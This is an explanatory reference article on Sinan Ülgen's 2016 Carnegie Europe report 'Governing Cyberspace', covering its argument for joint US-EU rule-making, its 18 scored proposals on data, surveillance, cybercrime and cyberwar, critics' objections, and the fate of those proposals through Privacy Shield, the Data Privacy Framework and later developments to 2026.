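# Sinan Ülgen's "Governing Cyberspace: A Road Map for Transatlantic Leadership" (2016) and what became of its proposals

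## What was the report, and why did it call for joint US and EU leadership?

In the policy report *Governing Cyberspace*, Sinan Ülgen argues that the United States and the European Union, which he calls the transatlantic partners, should together write the international rules for the internet and for conflict conducted through it. Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published the report on 18 January 2016. Seven chapters cover privacy, free expression, data flows, internet governance, electronic commerce, cybersecurity and cyberwar, and an eighth scores 18 proposed measures.

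Ülgen was then a visiting scholar at Carnegie Europe, where he worked on Turkish foreign policy, nuclear policy and transatlantic relations. He also chaired the Center for Economics and Foreign Policy Studies (EDAM), an independent think tank in Istanbul, and was a founding partner of Istanbul Economics, a public and regulatory affairs consulting firm.

Microsoft supported the publication and was Carnegie's partner for the launch. According to the programme, Carnegie Europe's *Digital Values* (2016), the launch brought 250 people to the Microsoft Center, where the company's president, Brad Smith, gave a keynote and a Microsoft policy director moderated the session on Ülgen's report. Microsoft had interests at stake, and in *Too Important to Fail*, its account of the day, Smith calls for a new deal on transatlantic data transfers and clearer limits on surveillance. Several of Ülgen's recommendations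 would suit such a company: freer data flows, no compulsory backdoors in software, and a code on government access to data that builds on a 2013 campaign led by Google and Microsoft. Others suit it less, such as his support for an international plan to stop multinationals shifting profits to low-tax countries. Carnegie attributes the views to Ülgen alone. The overlap is relevant when reading the data chapters, but it is not evidence that Microsoft shaped them.

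### The background in January 2016

In June 2013 the *Guardian* began publishing material from thousands of files taken by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. The files revealed surveillance on a scale that surprised even allied governments, some of it through PRISM, a programme involving large internet companies. Germany asked for the removal of the CIA's station chief in Berlin over the alleged tapping of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, though it later dropped its investigation for lack of evidence. Ülgen cites very uncertain estimates that the affair would cost American companies between $22 billion and $180 billion by 2016.

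The disclosures then led to the end of Safe Harbor. EU law allowed companies to send personal data abroad only where it would have adequate protection, and the EU had not found that the United States generally provided this. Safe Harbor, in place since 2000, allowed US companies to receive Europeans' data if they signed up to a set of privacy principles, and more than 4,500 had done so. Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish data regulator that, after Snowden's disclosures, his data could not be considered safe in the United States. On 6 October 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), declared Safe Harbor invalid. The judges reasoned that the principles bound companies but not the US authorities, and that US national security demands overrode the principles. They added that generalised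 official access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life, and that Europeans had no legal remedy.

The third event, an agreement between the US and China on economic cyber-espionage, looked more hopeful. Washington had long accused China of this practice, which means stealing business secrets through computer networks for commercial gain. President Obama called it "an act of aggression that has to stop", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. During that visit, on 24 and 25 September, the two presidents agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such theft. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments. They also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, as Rennack and Theohary record in *U.S.-China Cyber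 Agreement*, and a high-level dialogue to check on progress.

### The argument in four steps

Ülgen opens with the battle of Crécy in 1346, where English gunpowder surprised a French army. He describes digital networks as just as disruptive as gunpowder and much quicker to spread, and says policy has not kept up.

Ülgen adds that few international rules govern cyberspace. In early 2016 no binding multilateral rules covered data flows between countries. Governments had not agreed when a cyberattack counts as an armed attack that justifies self-defence under the UN Charter, or even which infrastructure deserves special protection. His own chapters show that some areas had more rules than others. Human rights treaties already protected expression online, and 47 states had ratified the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, which is open to states outside Europe. A UN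 group of government experts had also agreed in 2015 that existing international law applies to states' use of information technology.

Ülgen also argues that the United States and Europe have "a natural interest" in shaping the rules because of their economic and technological edge. On data flows he goes further, saying a joint approach "can easily become a global standard" because the two make up so much of the digital economy. His precedents are world trade, where Western powers wrote the rules, and climate change, where the EU led and the United States joined late. The trade precedent is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, Western differences over trade were never systemic, whereas liberal democracies disagree among themselves on cyber policy.

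The feasibility of Ülgen's whole plan therefore depends on the last step of his argument, the claim that Washington and Brussels agree on enough to begin. He identifies five areas where he thinks the two sides agree or nearly agree: government access to data that companies hold, a new instrument against cybercrime, trade penalties for economic cyber-espionage, controls on exports of surveillance technology, and a NATO mandate for cyber deterrence. Cyber deterrence means discouraging attacks through strong defences or the threat of a response, and Ülgen wants the alliance to debate offensive capabilities as well.

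### Where the governments stood

The country comparisons use three ideas. Cyber sovereignty is the view, held by China and Russia, that each state should control the internet within its borders. It leads naturally to intergovernmental governance, in which governments alone run the internet's shared systems, usually through the United Nations. The rival model is multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, technical bodies and user groups run those systems together. Its main example is ICANN, the non-profit corporation that manages the database linking domain names to numerical addresses. In January 2016, ICANN still did this under a US government contract.

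The table summarises the positions Ülgen assigns to the four main players. Data localisation, in the fourth column, is a legal requirement to store data on servers inside the country.

| | Privacy and state surveillance | Speech online | Sending data abroad | Control of the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Constitutional guarantees, but much wider surveillance after 2001; some limits on foreign collection from 2014 | Free speech beats privacy once information is public | Almost no geographic limits; a patchwork of federal and state privacy laws | Multistakeholder |
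| European Union | Data protection is a fundamental right and tends to outrank security | Speech and privacy carry almost equal weight | Only with adequate protection at the other end | Multistakeholder, but less centred on the United States |
| Russia | Security first; the security service has direct access to operators' servers | Officials can block sites without explanation; popular bloggers must register | Data localisation for citizens' personal data from September 2015 | Intergovernmental |
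| China | Security first, on grounds of cyber sovereignty | Bans on Google, Facebook and Twitter; real-name registration | Data localisation in practice, and by explicit rule for personal financial data | Intergovernmental, through the UN |

Liberal and authoritarian states differ in every column, most sharply on speech, but the US and EU rows also differ from each other. In May 2014 the EU's top court gave people the right to have search engines remove certain results about them, the "right to be forgotten". Google received 100,000 requests in four months and granted more than half. That right makes little sense under the American view Ülgen describes, in which speech takes priority once facts are public. On data transfers, the EU asked other countries to meet its own standard, while the United States wanted the EU to recognise industry codes of conduct. France, Germany and the UK also wanted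 more tax revenue from American web companies, while the United States wanted to keep such taxes low.

European countries also differed among themselves. Britain belonged to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing arrangement with the United States. Ülgen thought the Paris attacks of November 2015 might lead the continent to give security more weight.

Ülgen finds the United States and the EU closest on control of the internet. Even there, the European Commission complained in 2014 about "large-scale internet surveillance" and asked for more inclusive management, and the US government announced the same year that it would give up its control of ICANN. At a UN telecommunications conference in Dubai in 2012, China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and others tried to extend a binding telecommunications treaty to the internet. Ülgen counts 89 countries that backed the attempt and 55 that resisted it. The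 backers included Mexico, South Korea and Turkey, all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The proposals failed, but the level of support for them casts some doubt on the idea that other countries would follow the West's lead.

This is why the swing states matter to Ülgen. In 2011 India proposed a UN committee of 50 governments to oversee internet policy, with everyone else only advising. It argued that the multistakeholder model favours rich countries, which can afford to send experts to meetings. But in June 2015 Narendra Modi's government announced its support for that model. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, asked the UN General Assembly for more intergovernmental control in 2013, after the Snowden leaks, then saw a chance to present Brazil as a more reliable champion of multistakeholder governance than the United States. Brazil hosted NETmundial, a global multistakeholder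 meeting, in April 2014. Both countries were therefore moving towards the American and European position before the report came out, Brazil partly because it distrusted Washington.

### The nuclear comparison

Ülgen twice compares the present to the early nuclear age, when policy lagged about a decade behind the technology. He also notes that digital weapons, unlike nuclear ones, have no built-in barriers to their spread. As evidence, he writes that the world had only two nuclear powers a decade after the first use of the bomb. There were actually three, since Britain tested a plutonium device off Western Australia in October 1952, seven years after Hiroshima. His point still largely holds, because three is very few compared with the many governments and private groups that already had cyber tools by 2016.

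Ülgen draws two lessons from the comparison, one about restraint and one about threats. He wants rules akin to disarmament treaties, because a cyberweapon can copy itself and do damage its makers never planned. He also cites NATO's Nuclear Planning Group as a model for sharing offensive capabilities among allies. The bigger problem with the comparison is that a threat of retaliation works only against a known attacker, and he says himself that identifying the attacker is "immensely more difficult" in cyber conflict than in conventional conflict. An obvious example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly using at least four zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker, and so unpatched). Most observers blame the United States and Israel, but neither has ever publicly taken responsibility.

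### A Russian objection

Elena Zinovieva, a professor at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, draws a different lesson from the same history of arms control. In her review of the report for the Russian International Affairs Council, she points out that arms control grew out of dealings between enemies. Washington and Moscow began to cooperate once the Cuban missile crisis had shown both how vulnerable they were. The comparison therefore supports talks between rivals more than it supports the report's plan to begin with an agreement between allies.

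She mainly objects that seeking leadership turns rule-making into a zero-sum game. She argues that governments could look for solutions that benefit everyone if they treated cyberspace as a shared resource, like outer space, and she suggests starting with the work of the UN expert group. She also calls the recommendations "rather fragile", because the United States had surveilled its own NATO allies. Her position is close to her government's, but that doesn't refute her objections. Nor does the fact that she overstates Ülgen's position. She writes that he thinks only the United States and the EU have the technology and the vision to manage cyberspace, when he claims only that they have an advantage and an interest in doing so.

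Ülgen had partly answered the zero-sum charge in advance. He wants the UN to promote global norms on data confidentiality and spread good practice in overseeing surveillance. He suggests that Washington and Brussels, having rejected a code of conduct sponsored by China and Russia, reconsider a narrower multilateral instrument against cybercrime. On cyberwar, he recommends high-level bilateral talks about red lines, through the working groups that the United States already had with China and with Russia. Everyone gains if hospitals and power grids are off limits, so that part of his plan is not zero-sum. Zinovieva has the better case on control of the internet. Either governments alone run the shared systems or they do not, so a transatlantic win there is a defeat for Moscow and Beijing.

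Her point about surveillance is harder to answer, and Ülgen more or less grants it. He writes that the transatlantic differences over surveillance may well be "unbridgeable", and he scales down his ambitions for privacy accordingly. In two short articles, his emphasis moves closer to her view. Four days before the report appeared, Ülgen (2016), in *Cyberspace and the World Order*, attributed the lack of joint action partly to "differences in political, social, and cultural norms". By June, Ulgen (2016), in *Better rule making for cyberspace will require bridging the transatlantic divide*, named a more specific cause, the "corrosive impact" of the electronic surveillance that Snowden disclosed. He hoped that the data privacy talks then taking place between Washington and Brussels would repair the relationship.

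Ülgen's June article also contains an example that counts against his thesis. He now expected cybersecurity rules to grow out of a network of bilateral agreements, and his model was the US-China deal (which he misdates to October). He wrote that it led to the G20 declaration of November 2015, the first shared commitment to restraint by the leaders of the largest economies. That deal was between two rivals, much as Zinovieva's reading of the Cold War would suggest, and the EU was not a party to it.

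## What did the report propose, and how did it rank its proposals?

Ülgen closes with a table of 18 measures, each scored from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on likelihood and impact. Likelihood is his estimate of how likely the United States and the EU are to converge on a measure, and impact is his estimate of the global effect if they do. Five of the measures are his main proposals, which match the five areas of agreement that his argument depends on. He explains some of them in only a few sentences and leaves much unspecified.

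### The five headline proposals

Ülgen doubts that the two sides will ever agree on surveillance as a whole, so he proposes a joint code of conduct covering only dealings between government agencies and the companies that hold people's data. He starts from the demands that eight American technology companies published in December 2013. The companies asked governments to limit data collection, accept legal oversight, and let companies publish the number and nature of the requests they receive. They also wanted freedom to store data in different countries and a framework for requests from one government to another.

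He also proposes "digital due process", under which governments would standardise, as far as possible, how they ask companies to remove content or hand over user data. Each company was handling such requests in its own way. Twitter received 1,003 removal requests in the first half of 2015, 718 of them from Turkey, and removed content in 42 percent of cases.

Under the code, the United States and the EU's member states would also promise not to force companies to build backdoors, which are deliberate openings that let the authorities into software or encrypted messages. The usual argument against backdoors is that criminals can find them too. Ülgen thinks two court rulings make a code easier to agree on. In April 2014 the EU's top court rejected mandatory data retention, and in May 2015 a US appeals court in New York found the NSA's bulk collection of phone records illegal. But neither ruling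 dealt with encryption, and Ülgen himself says that governments were pressing companies for backdoors and that the Paris attacks had just revived that debate. His likelihood score of 2 seems fair for the rules on data access but generous for the promise on backdoors.

Ülgen's cybercrime proposal is meant to win agreement where a broader negotiation failed. Western governments had rejected the Chinese and Russian code of conduct because they thought it would legitimise censorship. Ülgen suggests a narrower instrument, limited to preventing crime, that would focus on helping countries detect attacks and use forensic evidence to work out who was responsible. Governments that disagree about censorship can still share an interest in identifying cybercriminals. Carnegie Europe (2016) argues in a two-page brief that better analysis identifies more culprits, which deters future attacks.

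This proposal leaves two problems unresolved. Countries that investigate attacks together have to tell each other how the attackers got in, and Western governments feared that rivals would exploit what they learned. Ülgen reports this fear but does not say how the instrument would deal with it. He also doesn't say how the instrument would fit with the Budapest Convention, which he wants every country to join. India had already complained that the convention neglected developing countries' views, and a second agreement would give it a reason to stay out of the convention.

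Ülgen's third proposal is to amend the international trade rules administered by the World Trade Organization (WTO) to allow a penalty against whoever benefits from the theft of a company's secrets by hackers. The existing rules gave a company no remedy if it lost business because of such a theft. The proposal makes some sense, because the hackers themselves are hard to reach and a company that sells its products abroad has more to lose. The security firm Mandiant had traced thefts from at least 141 organisations to a single unit of the Chinese army, and a US indictment of five Chinese officers in 2014 could do little while they stayed in China.

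However, Ülgen does not say what the penalty would be, who would impose it, or how a victim would prove that a rival's product came from stolen secrets. He acknowledges that every WTO member would have to consent. To avoid this requirement, he proposes using the Trade in Services Agreement (TiSA), which a smaller group of governments was then negotiating. But TiSA would bind only its parties, and China was not one of them.

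Ülgen argued for export norms on the grounds that illiberal governments need up-to-date technology to monitor and censor their citizens, so the countries that sell it should agree on what not to sell. The United States and the EU already had a working group on cybersecurity and cybercrime, an annual dialogue on the information society, and a broader cyber dialogue launched in March 2014. Ülgen proposed using these to write a code of conduct.

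The proposed transatlantic code had a precedent. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, had covered surveillance software since December 2013. Ülgen mentions this only in an endnote about zero-days. The existing controls make his likelihood score of 3 more plausible. His impact score of 3 is more doubtful, because a transatlantic code would restrain only transatlantic sellers. He notes elsewhere that China cut the number of foreign technology brands approved for certain state purchases by a third between 2012 and 2014 and replaced them with Chinese products.

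Finally, Ülgen wants NATO to go beyond defence. After cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, the alliance set up a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, and in 2010 it called for cyber deterrence to become part of its defence planning. He argues that it went no further because the United States refused to discuss offensive capabilities even with allies. American officials believed their lead was large enough to deter attackers without a public doctrine. Ülgen disagrees, because a response that adversaries know nothing about cannot deter them. He also quotes James Lewis, an American security analyst, who warned that secrecy makes opponents more likely to miscalculate.

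The plan has three steps. The allies might first declare cyberspace an operational theatre, alongside land, sea and air, at their 2016 summit in Warsaw. They would then debate using offensive cyber capabilities on the alliance's behalf, and finally work out how the few members with such capabilities would share them. Ülgen thought Washington was ready for this because hackers linked to the Chinese government had stolen the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, and officials had begun to talk about responding more openly. But the theft was espionage against a government, which the United States treats as a job for counterintelligence, so it is unclear that a tougher NATO would have prevented it.

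### The other 13 measures

Most of the other proposals would extend arrangements that already existed or were under negotiation. On surveillance, Ülgen wants governments to share more online data with each other. The September 2015 "umbrella agreement" on data for law enforcement was a model for this, and gave people a right to legal redress for unlawful access. He also proposes an international instrument, probably negotiated at the UN, that would require intelligence agencies to respect data protection standards, but he thinks agreement is unlikely.

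Two measures on free expression support existing groups. The Global Network Initiative, founded in 2008 with the backing of Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, brings companies, non-profits, universities and investors together to set standards for responding to government requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, left in 2013 because it had lost confidence in the initiative after the Snowden leaks. Ülgen hopes more European companies will join the initiative. The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments, 29 in late 2015, that promotes human rights online. It had grown slowly, and he thinks a more diverse membership would give it more influence.

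The measures on data flows are more ambitious. The first would write free data flows into the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), the trade deal the United States and the EU were negotiating. The European Commission refused to bargain over data protection in those talks. Ülgen hoped it would relax once the EU had passed its new privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, and would accept a common minimum standard instead of demanding that partners adopt European rules. The second would replace Safe Harbor, which he thought would depend heavily on whether Washington let Europeans sue over misuse of their data. The third would make different privacy systems work together. For example, a company certified under the EU's rules for transfers within a corporate group would find it easier to meet the privacy rules of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC),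 and vice versa.

On internet governance, Ülgen proposes giving more weight to ICANN's advisory committee of governments, which might satisfy states that want a bigger role without handing them control. He would also strengthen the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed annual discussion that makes no decisions, by giving it more money, subsidizing participants from developing countries, and perhaps holding more meetings.

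Both measures on electronic commerce rely on TiSA. One is a permanent, binding ban on customs duties on electronic communications. The other is commitments against rules that force foreign suppliers to open a local office or store data locally. Ülgen thought that the United States and the European Union had earned some goodwill among developing countries by backing the plan against profit shifting, and could use it to promote these measures.

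The last two proposals concern crime and conflict. One is to bring every country into the Budapest Convention. Only eight members were from outside Europe, and Greece, Ireland and Sweden had not ratified it. The EU was already tying its funding for cybersecurity training abroad to acceptance of the convention. The other is an instrument on zero-days, software flaws unknown to the maker, that would at least make selling them a crime and limit how governments use them. An intelligence agency that discovers such a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep quiet and use it while everyone else remains exposed. A review group set up by the White House after the Snowden leaks had recommended fixing these flaws quickly, with rare exceptions for important intelligence work.

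### What the scores show

The table lists all 18 measures with Ülgen's scores. The headline proposals are in italics, and the numbers after each theme are his likelihood and impact scores for the theme as a whole.

| Theme | Measure | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online surveillance (1, 2) | *Norms for government and industry on access to online data* | 2 | 3 |
| | More sharing of online data between governments | 3 | 2 |
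| | International instrument on data protection by intelligence agencies | 1 | 2 |
| Freedom of expression online (3, 3) | Support for the Global Network Initiative | 3 | 1 |
| | Expansion of the Freedom Online Coalition | 3 | 2 |
| | *Norms for exports of surveillance technology* | 3 | 3 |
| Cross-border data flows (1, 3) | Freer data flows through TTIP | 1 | 3 |
| | A stronger Safe Harbor | 3 | 1 |
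| | Mechanisms to make privacy systems work together | 1 | 3 |
| Internet governance (3, 2) | More power for ICANN's committee of governments | 3 | 1 |
| | A stronger Internet Governance Forum | 3 | 1 |
| Electronic commerce (2, 1) | Permanent ban on customs duties on electronic communications | 3 | 1 |
| | More liberal TiSA commitments on electronic commerce | 3 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity (2, 3) | Universal membership of the Budapest Convention | 3 | 3 |
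| | *Multilateral instrument to prevent cybercrime* | 2 | 3 |
| | *Trade penalty for economic cyber-espionage* | 3 | 2 |
| Cyberwar (2, 3) | Instrument to limit the use of zero-days | 1 | 2 |
| | *More robust NATO approach to cyber deterrence* | 2 | 3 |

Eleven measures have a likelihood score of 3, three have 2 and four have 1. This appears to support the claim that Washington and Brussels agree on enough to begin, though the measures with the highest likelihood scores tend to have less impact. Those eleven have an average impact score of 1.6, against 2.7 for the other seven, and they include all six measures with the lowest impact score. Only the export norms and the Budapest Convention score 3 on both.

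Ülgen never combines the likelihood and impact scores, but multiplying them, which is this reference's own calculation, gives a rough measure of how much each proposal is worth pursuing. The trade penalty, for example, gets 3 × 2 = 6, while freer data flows through TTIP get 1 × 3 = 3. Eight measures reach 6 or more. Multiplying such coarse scores is crude, but it makes little difference here because the same eight are the only measures that score above 1 on both likelihood and impact.

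The eight proposals include the five headline ones, plus the Budapest Convention, the Freedom Online Coalition and data sharing between governments. Ülgen doesn't explain why he left these three out of his headlines, but they all extend existing arrangements, so he may have preferred proposals that sounded new. The convention is the most surprising omission, since it scores higher than four of the five he chose.

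These numbers are hard to check because the table gives "Author's evaluation" as its source and sets out no criteria. A stronger Safe Harbor, for instance, gets the lowest impact score, although thousands of companies had relied on the old one. Some themes' scores also don't match the scores of their measures. Internet governance has an impact of 2 although both its measures have 1, and electronic commerce has a likelihood of 2 although both its measures have 3. Perhaps Ülgen scored each theme as a whole policy area, though he doesn't say so. This would make sense for electronic commerce, where the two sides disagreed about taxing web companies and none of the 18 measures deals with tax.

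More importantly, the likelihood score rates only agreement between the United States and the EU, which doesn't guarantee that a measure will be adopted. The two could conclude a data-access code or a new Safe Harbor by themselves, but most of the other measures need other parties. The Budapest Convention cannot become universal without Russia and China, and NATO decides by consensus among its own members, which in 2016 included Turkey, Canada and Norway but not Sweden or Ireland. The clearest case is the trade penalty, which has a likelihood score of 3 even though any WTO member could block it, including China, the country most often accused of the theft it would punish.

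### Does the United States spy for economic advantage?

Even as a rating of transatlantic agreement, the 3 depends on the US government wanting such a penalty. Ülgen gives a reason to doubt this when he writes that the US government does not deny that it routinely spies "to advance American economic advantage". He uses this to explain its reluctance to lead on cybersecurity rules. If he meant stealing designs for American companies, then by supporting the penalty the United States would be asking the WTO to punish its own exporters.

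Ülgen's statement is accurate but omits an important distinction. It has no endnote, and it closely follows a sentence in David Sanger's 2014 *New York Times* article, *Fine Line Seen in U.S. Spying on Companies*, which goes on to draw that distinction. According to American officials, the NSA could not spy on Airbus and give the results to its American rival Boeing, but it could spy on foreign trade negotiators and pass the results to US trade officials, which would help American industries in general.

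This distinction was official policy. The White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), known as PPD-28, let agencies collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies, and not to give US companies a competitive advantage. Under a footnote, some economic purposes, such as identifying breaches of trade rules or sanctions, do not count as competitive advantage. Ülgen mentions a directive of January 2014 in his chapter on privacy, but not in his discussion of economic spying.

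In October 2022 the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022) cancelled most of PPD-28, including this rule. The White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022), issued the same day, restated the rule in similar words.

The rule is narrower than it might seem. Jack Goldsmith (2015), in *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage*, points out that the US position permits economic spying on foreign governments and even the theft of trade secrets from foreign firms, as long as the agencies do not steal for American firms or give them the results to make them more competitive. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, cites a 1996 report in which the NSA estimated that its interceptions had benefited US industry by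 tens of billions of dollars over several years. Officials were fairly open about the practice. After a Brazilian broadcaster reported that the NSA had monitored the state oil company Petrobras, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said it was "not a secret" that his agencies collected economic and financial information (The Washington Times, 2013).

The text of a directive cannot show whether agencies obey it. The NSA also targeted Joaquín Almunia, the EU's competition commissioner, who was handling cases involving Apple, Intel and Microsoft. Sanger thought the intercepted material was probably very specific to those companies. Former intelligence officials told him that companies are not given intelligence that might help them compete, but it remained unclear what, if anything, the companies had learned.

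Restoring the qualification makes American support for a trade penalty easier to believe, because the penalty could then punish only the kind of economic spying that the United States forbids itself. For the same reason, other countries have less cause to agree. Goldsmith (2014), in *The U.S. Corporate Theft Principle*, finds no basis in international law for the American distinction. He thinks it obviously serves a country that has a great deal of intellectual property and does a great deal of spying, and he had seen no convincing reply to China's complaint that it is self-serving. The indictment of the five Chinese officers made the distinction look even less principled, because some of the charges involved spying on a steelworkers' union and a solar company, apparently to learn about trade complaints.

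The EU might not have accepted the US rule either. Its competition commissioner had been a target, and the rule would have allowed spying on him to help American trade officials. The EU could reasonably have asked for a wider ban than the United States would accept, so a likelihood score of 2 would have been easier to defend.

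## What became of its proposals on personal data and digital trade?

A new Safe Harbor was the first to come about of the eight measures Ülgen proposed on surveillance, data flows and electronic commerce. He had rated it very likely and of little global importance. The United States and the EU have agreed on a replacement twice since then. EU judges struck down the first, and a challenge to the second was pending before them in November 2026.

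### Replacing Safe Harbor

Negotiators announced Privacy Shield on 2 February 2016, two weeks after the report appeared, and the European Commission approved it that July. Later in February 2016, Congress passed the Judicial Redress Act, which gave Europeans the right to sue that Ülgen had thought so important. The act covers records that US agencies receive for law enforcement, but not interception by the NSA. For complaints about surveillance, Privacy Shield offered only an ombudsperson in the State Department.

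This did not satisfy the EU's top court. EU law requires "adequate" protection abroad, which the court interprets as protection essentially equivalent to that inside the EU, even if the foreign rules differ. Where foreign authorities can access the data, surveillance must be limited to what is strictly necessary, and people must have access to an independent body that can give those authorities binding orders.

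The Court of Justice of the European Union invalidated Privacy Shield in July 2020, finding that it failed on both counts. The rules for some US surveillance programmes set no limits on the agencies' powers and gave foreigners no guarantees, while the ombudsperson was not sufficiently independent and could not bind the intelligence services (*The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250*, 2020). Ülgen was right that legal redress would be decisive, but the redress that mattered was against the intelligence services.

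The judges left companies another route, standard contractual clauses, which are model contracts that commit the recipient to EU standards. A contract cannot bind a foreign government, however, so companies must check whether the law in the recipient's country allows it to keep its promises. If it does not, regulators must stop the transfer. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers under these clauses and ordered the company to suspend the transfers.

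By then a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, was close. In October 2022, President Biden had ordered that signals intelligence collection be limited to what is necessary and proportionate. His order also led to a Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints and can issue decisions that bind the intelligence agencies. The Commission approved the framework on this basis on 10 July 2023.

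Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, one level below the Court of Justice, to annul it. He argued that the review court depends on the US executive and that US agencies collect Europeans' data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Protection des données* (2025), the judges found that the review court's independence was sufficiently protected, since only the attorney general can dismiss its members, and only for cause. They also held that bulk collection needs judicial review, but that this can come afterwards.

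That ruling doesn't cover later changes to US law, because the General Court assessed the law as it stood in July 2023. If the law changes, the Commission can suspend, amend or repeal its approval.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), lists four grounds. One concerns how the United States appoints and dismisses the review court's judges. Another is whether that court can count as a tribunal "established by law" if it does not rest on a statute. A third repeats the argument about prior authorisation, and the last challenges the president's power to secretly expand the purposes of bulk collection. The ground about the statute looks awkward for the Commission, because fixing the problem would take an act of Congress, not just another assurance from Washington.

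A more recent problem is the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, which upheld the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC polices companies' promises under the framework, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee data protection. The campaign group noyb, in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), counted 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's approval of the framework. Its founder, Maximillian Schrems, who brought down both earlier arrangements, called for an orderly withdrawal of the approval. In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, asked the Commission for a review.

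The officials in charge are calmer. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce, who saw no "practical impact" because the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission added that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework, not government access. Greenstein doesn't really answer the objection, because the issue under the Charter is whether the FTC is independent, not whether it will act. Klingvall's distinction is stronger, but noyb points out that the review court's independence also rests on an executive order, which a president can change at will.

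The framework is working for now, with more than 3,700 organisations taking part in November 2026, fewer than Safe Harbor had at its end. In *Tech 2030*, the Washington think tank CEPA calls the road to agreement "long and painful" and wants both sides to keep the framework. In *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, Nash (2025) judged it politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington, and *Slaughter* confirmed this within eight months. Ülgen's likelihood score of 3 was correct about the two governments, which agreed each time, but it did not account for the judges, who can undo whatever the governments agree.

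### Data flows in trade deals and certificates

Ülgen thought TTIP was unlikely to secure free data flows, and it never came close to doing so. Negotiators held their last round in October 2016, and the talks stopped after Donald Trump won the presidential election a month later. In April 2019 the EU's governments declared the negotiating mandate obsolete.

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, but the law did not soften the EU's position as Ülgen had hoped it would. Two years later, the Commission settled on model clauses for trade deals that ban data localisation but make data protection non-negotiable. It has since agreed rules on data flows with partners including Britain and Japan, but not with the United States.

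The United States also lost its best precedent when Trump withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in January 2017. This trade deal with eleven other countries, which Ülgen had cited, required members to let data cross borders unless they had a legitimate public policy reason not to.

The proposal to make privacy systems work together produced an institution, though mostly without the EU. The United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Singapore and Taiwan set up the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum in April 2022. The forum opened APEC's certification scheme to countries outside the Asia-Pacific. Under the scheme, an approved company follows a common set of privacy rules wherever it sends data. Britain became the forum's first associate in 2023, and the forum began issuing its own certificates in June 2025.

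The GDPR recognises European certificates as one possible basis for transfers, but the EU does not accept the APEC version as equivalent. When it approved data transfers to Japan in 2019, it barred Japanese companies from passing Europeans' data on to a third country on the basis of the recipient's APEC certificate alone. Ülgen gave this measure a likelihood of 1, and that rating has held up well. An American certificate based on a company's own practices does not show what the government can do with the data, which is what EU judges ask.

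### Police requests and intelligence access

Sharing more data between governments was the easiest of the three surveillance measures, and the EU and the United States quickly carried out part of it. They signed the umbrella agreement in June 2016, and it took effect in February 2017. Besides providing the right to redress, it limits how police and prosecutors use the data they exchange and how long they keep it. It does not itself authorise transfers, so investigators still need a separate legal basis for each one.

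Governments also still needed a quick way to get evidence from companies abroad. The problem became urgent when Microsoft refused to give US prosecutors emails it stored in Ireland. Congress ended the dispute in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which makes companies under US jurisdiction produce data they control, wherever they keep it. The act also lets the US government sign agreements under which trusted foreign governments can send their requests directly to American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements.

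The law weakened the business case for storing data in Europe to keep it away from American investigators. Ülgen had described Microsoft's November 2015 plan to keep European customers' data in Germany, with Deutsche Telekom as trustee, and thought other companies might follow. Microsoft stopped taking new customers for the service in 2018.

The EU and the United States opened talks on an agreement of their own in September 2019. The EU had to settle its internal rules first, and the talks resumed in 2023 once it had. Those rules, due to apply from August 2026, let a prosecutor in one member state send a standard order to a service provider in another, which normally has ten days to answer. This is close to the "digital due process" that Ülgen wanted, but only inside the EU. The EU and the United States still had no agreement at the end of 2025.

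The nearest thing to his code of conduct came from the OECD. In December 2022 its 38 members and the EU adopted a declaration on government access to personal data held by companies, after the Privacy Shield ruling had made the subject urgent. They affirmed seven principles that they said their laws already shared:

- a legal basis for access
- legitimate aims
- prior approval
- careful handling of the data
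- transparency
- oversight
- redress

The declaration has more signatories and fewer commitments than Ülgen's code. It covers intelligence agencies as well as the police, and its signatories include Japan, Mexico and Turkey. But it deals only with personal data, not the removal of content, and it neither standardises requests nor contains a promise about backdoors. It describes existing practice among democracies, so signing it required little change.

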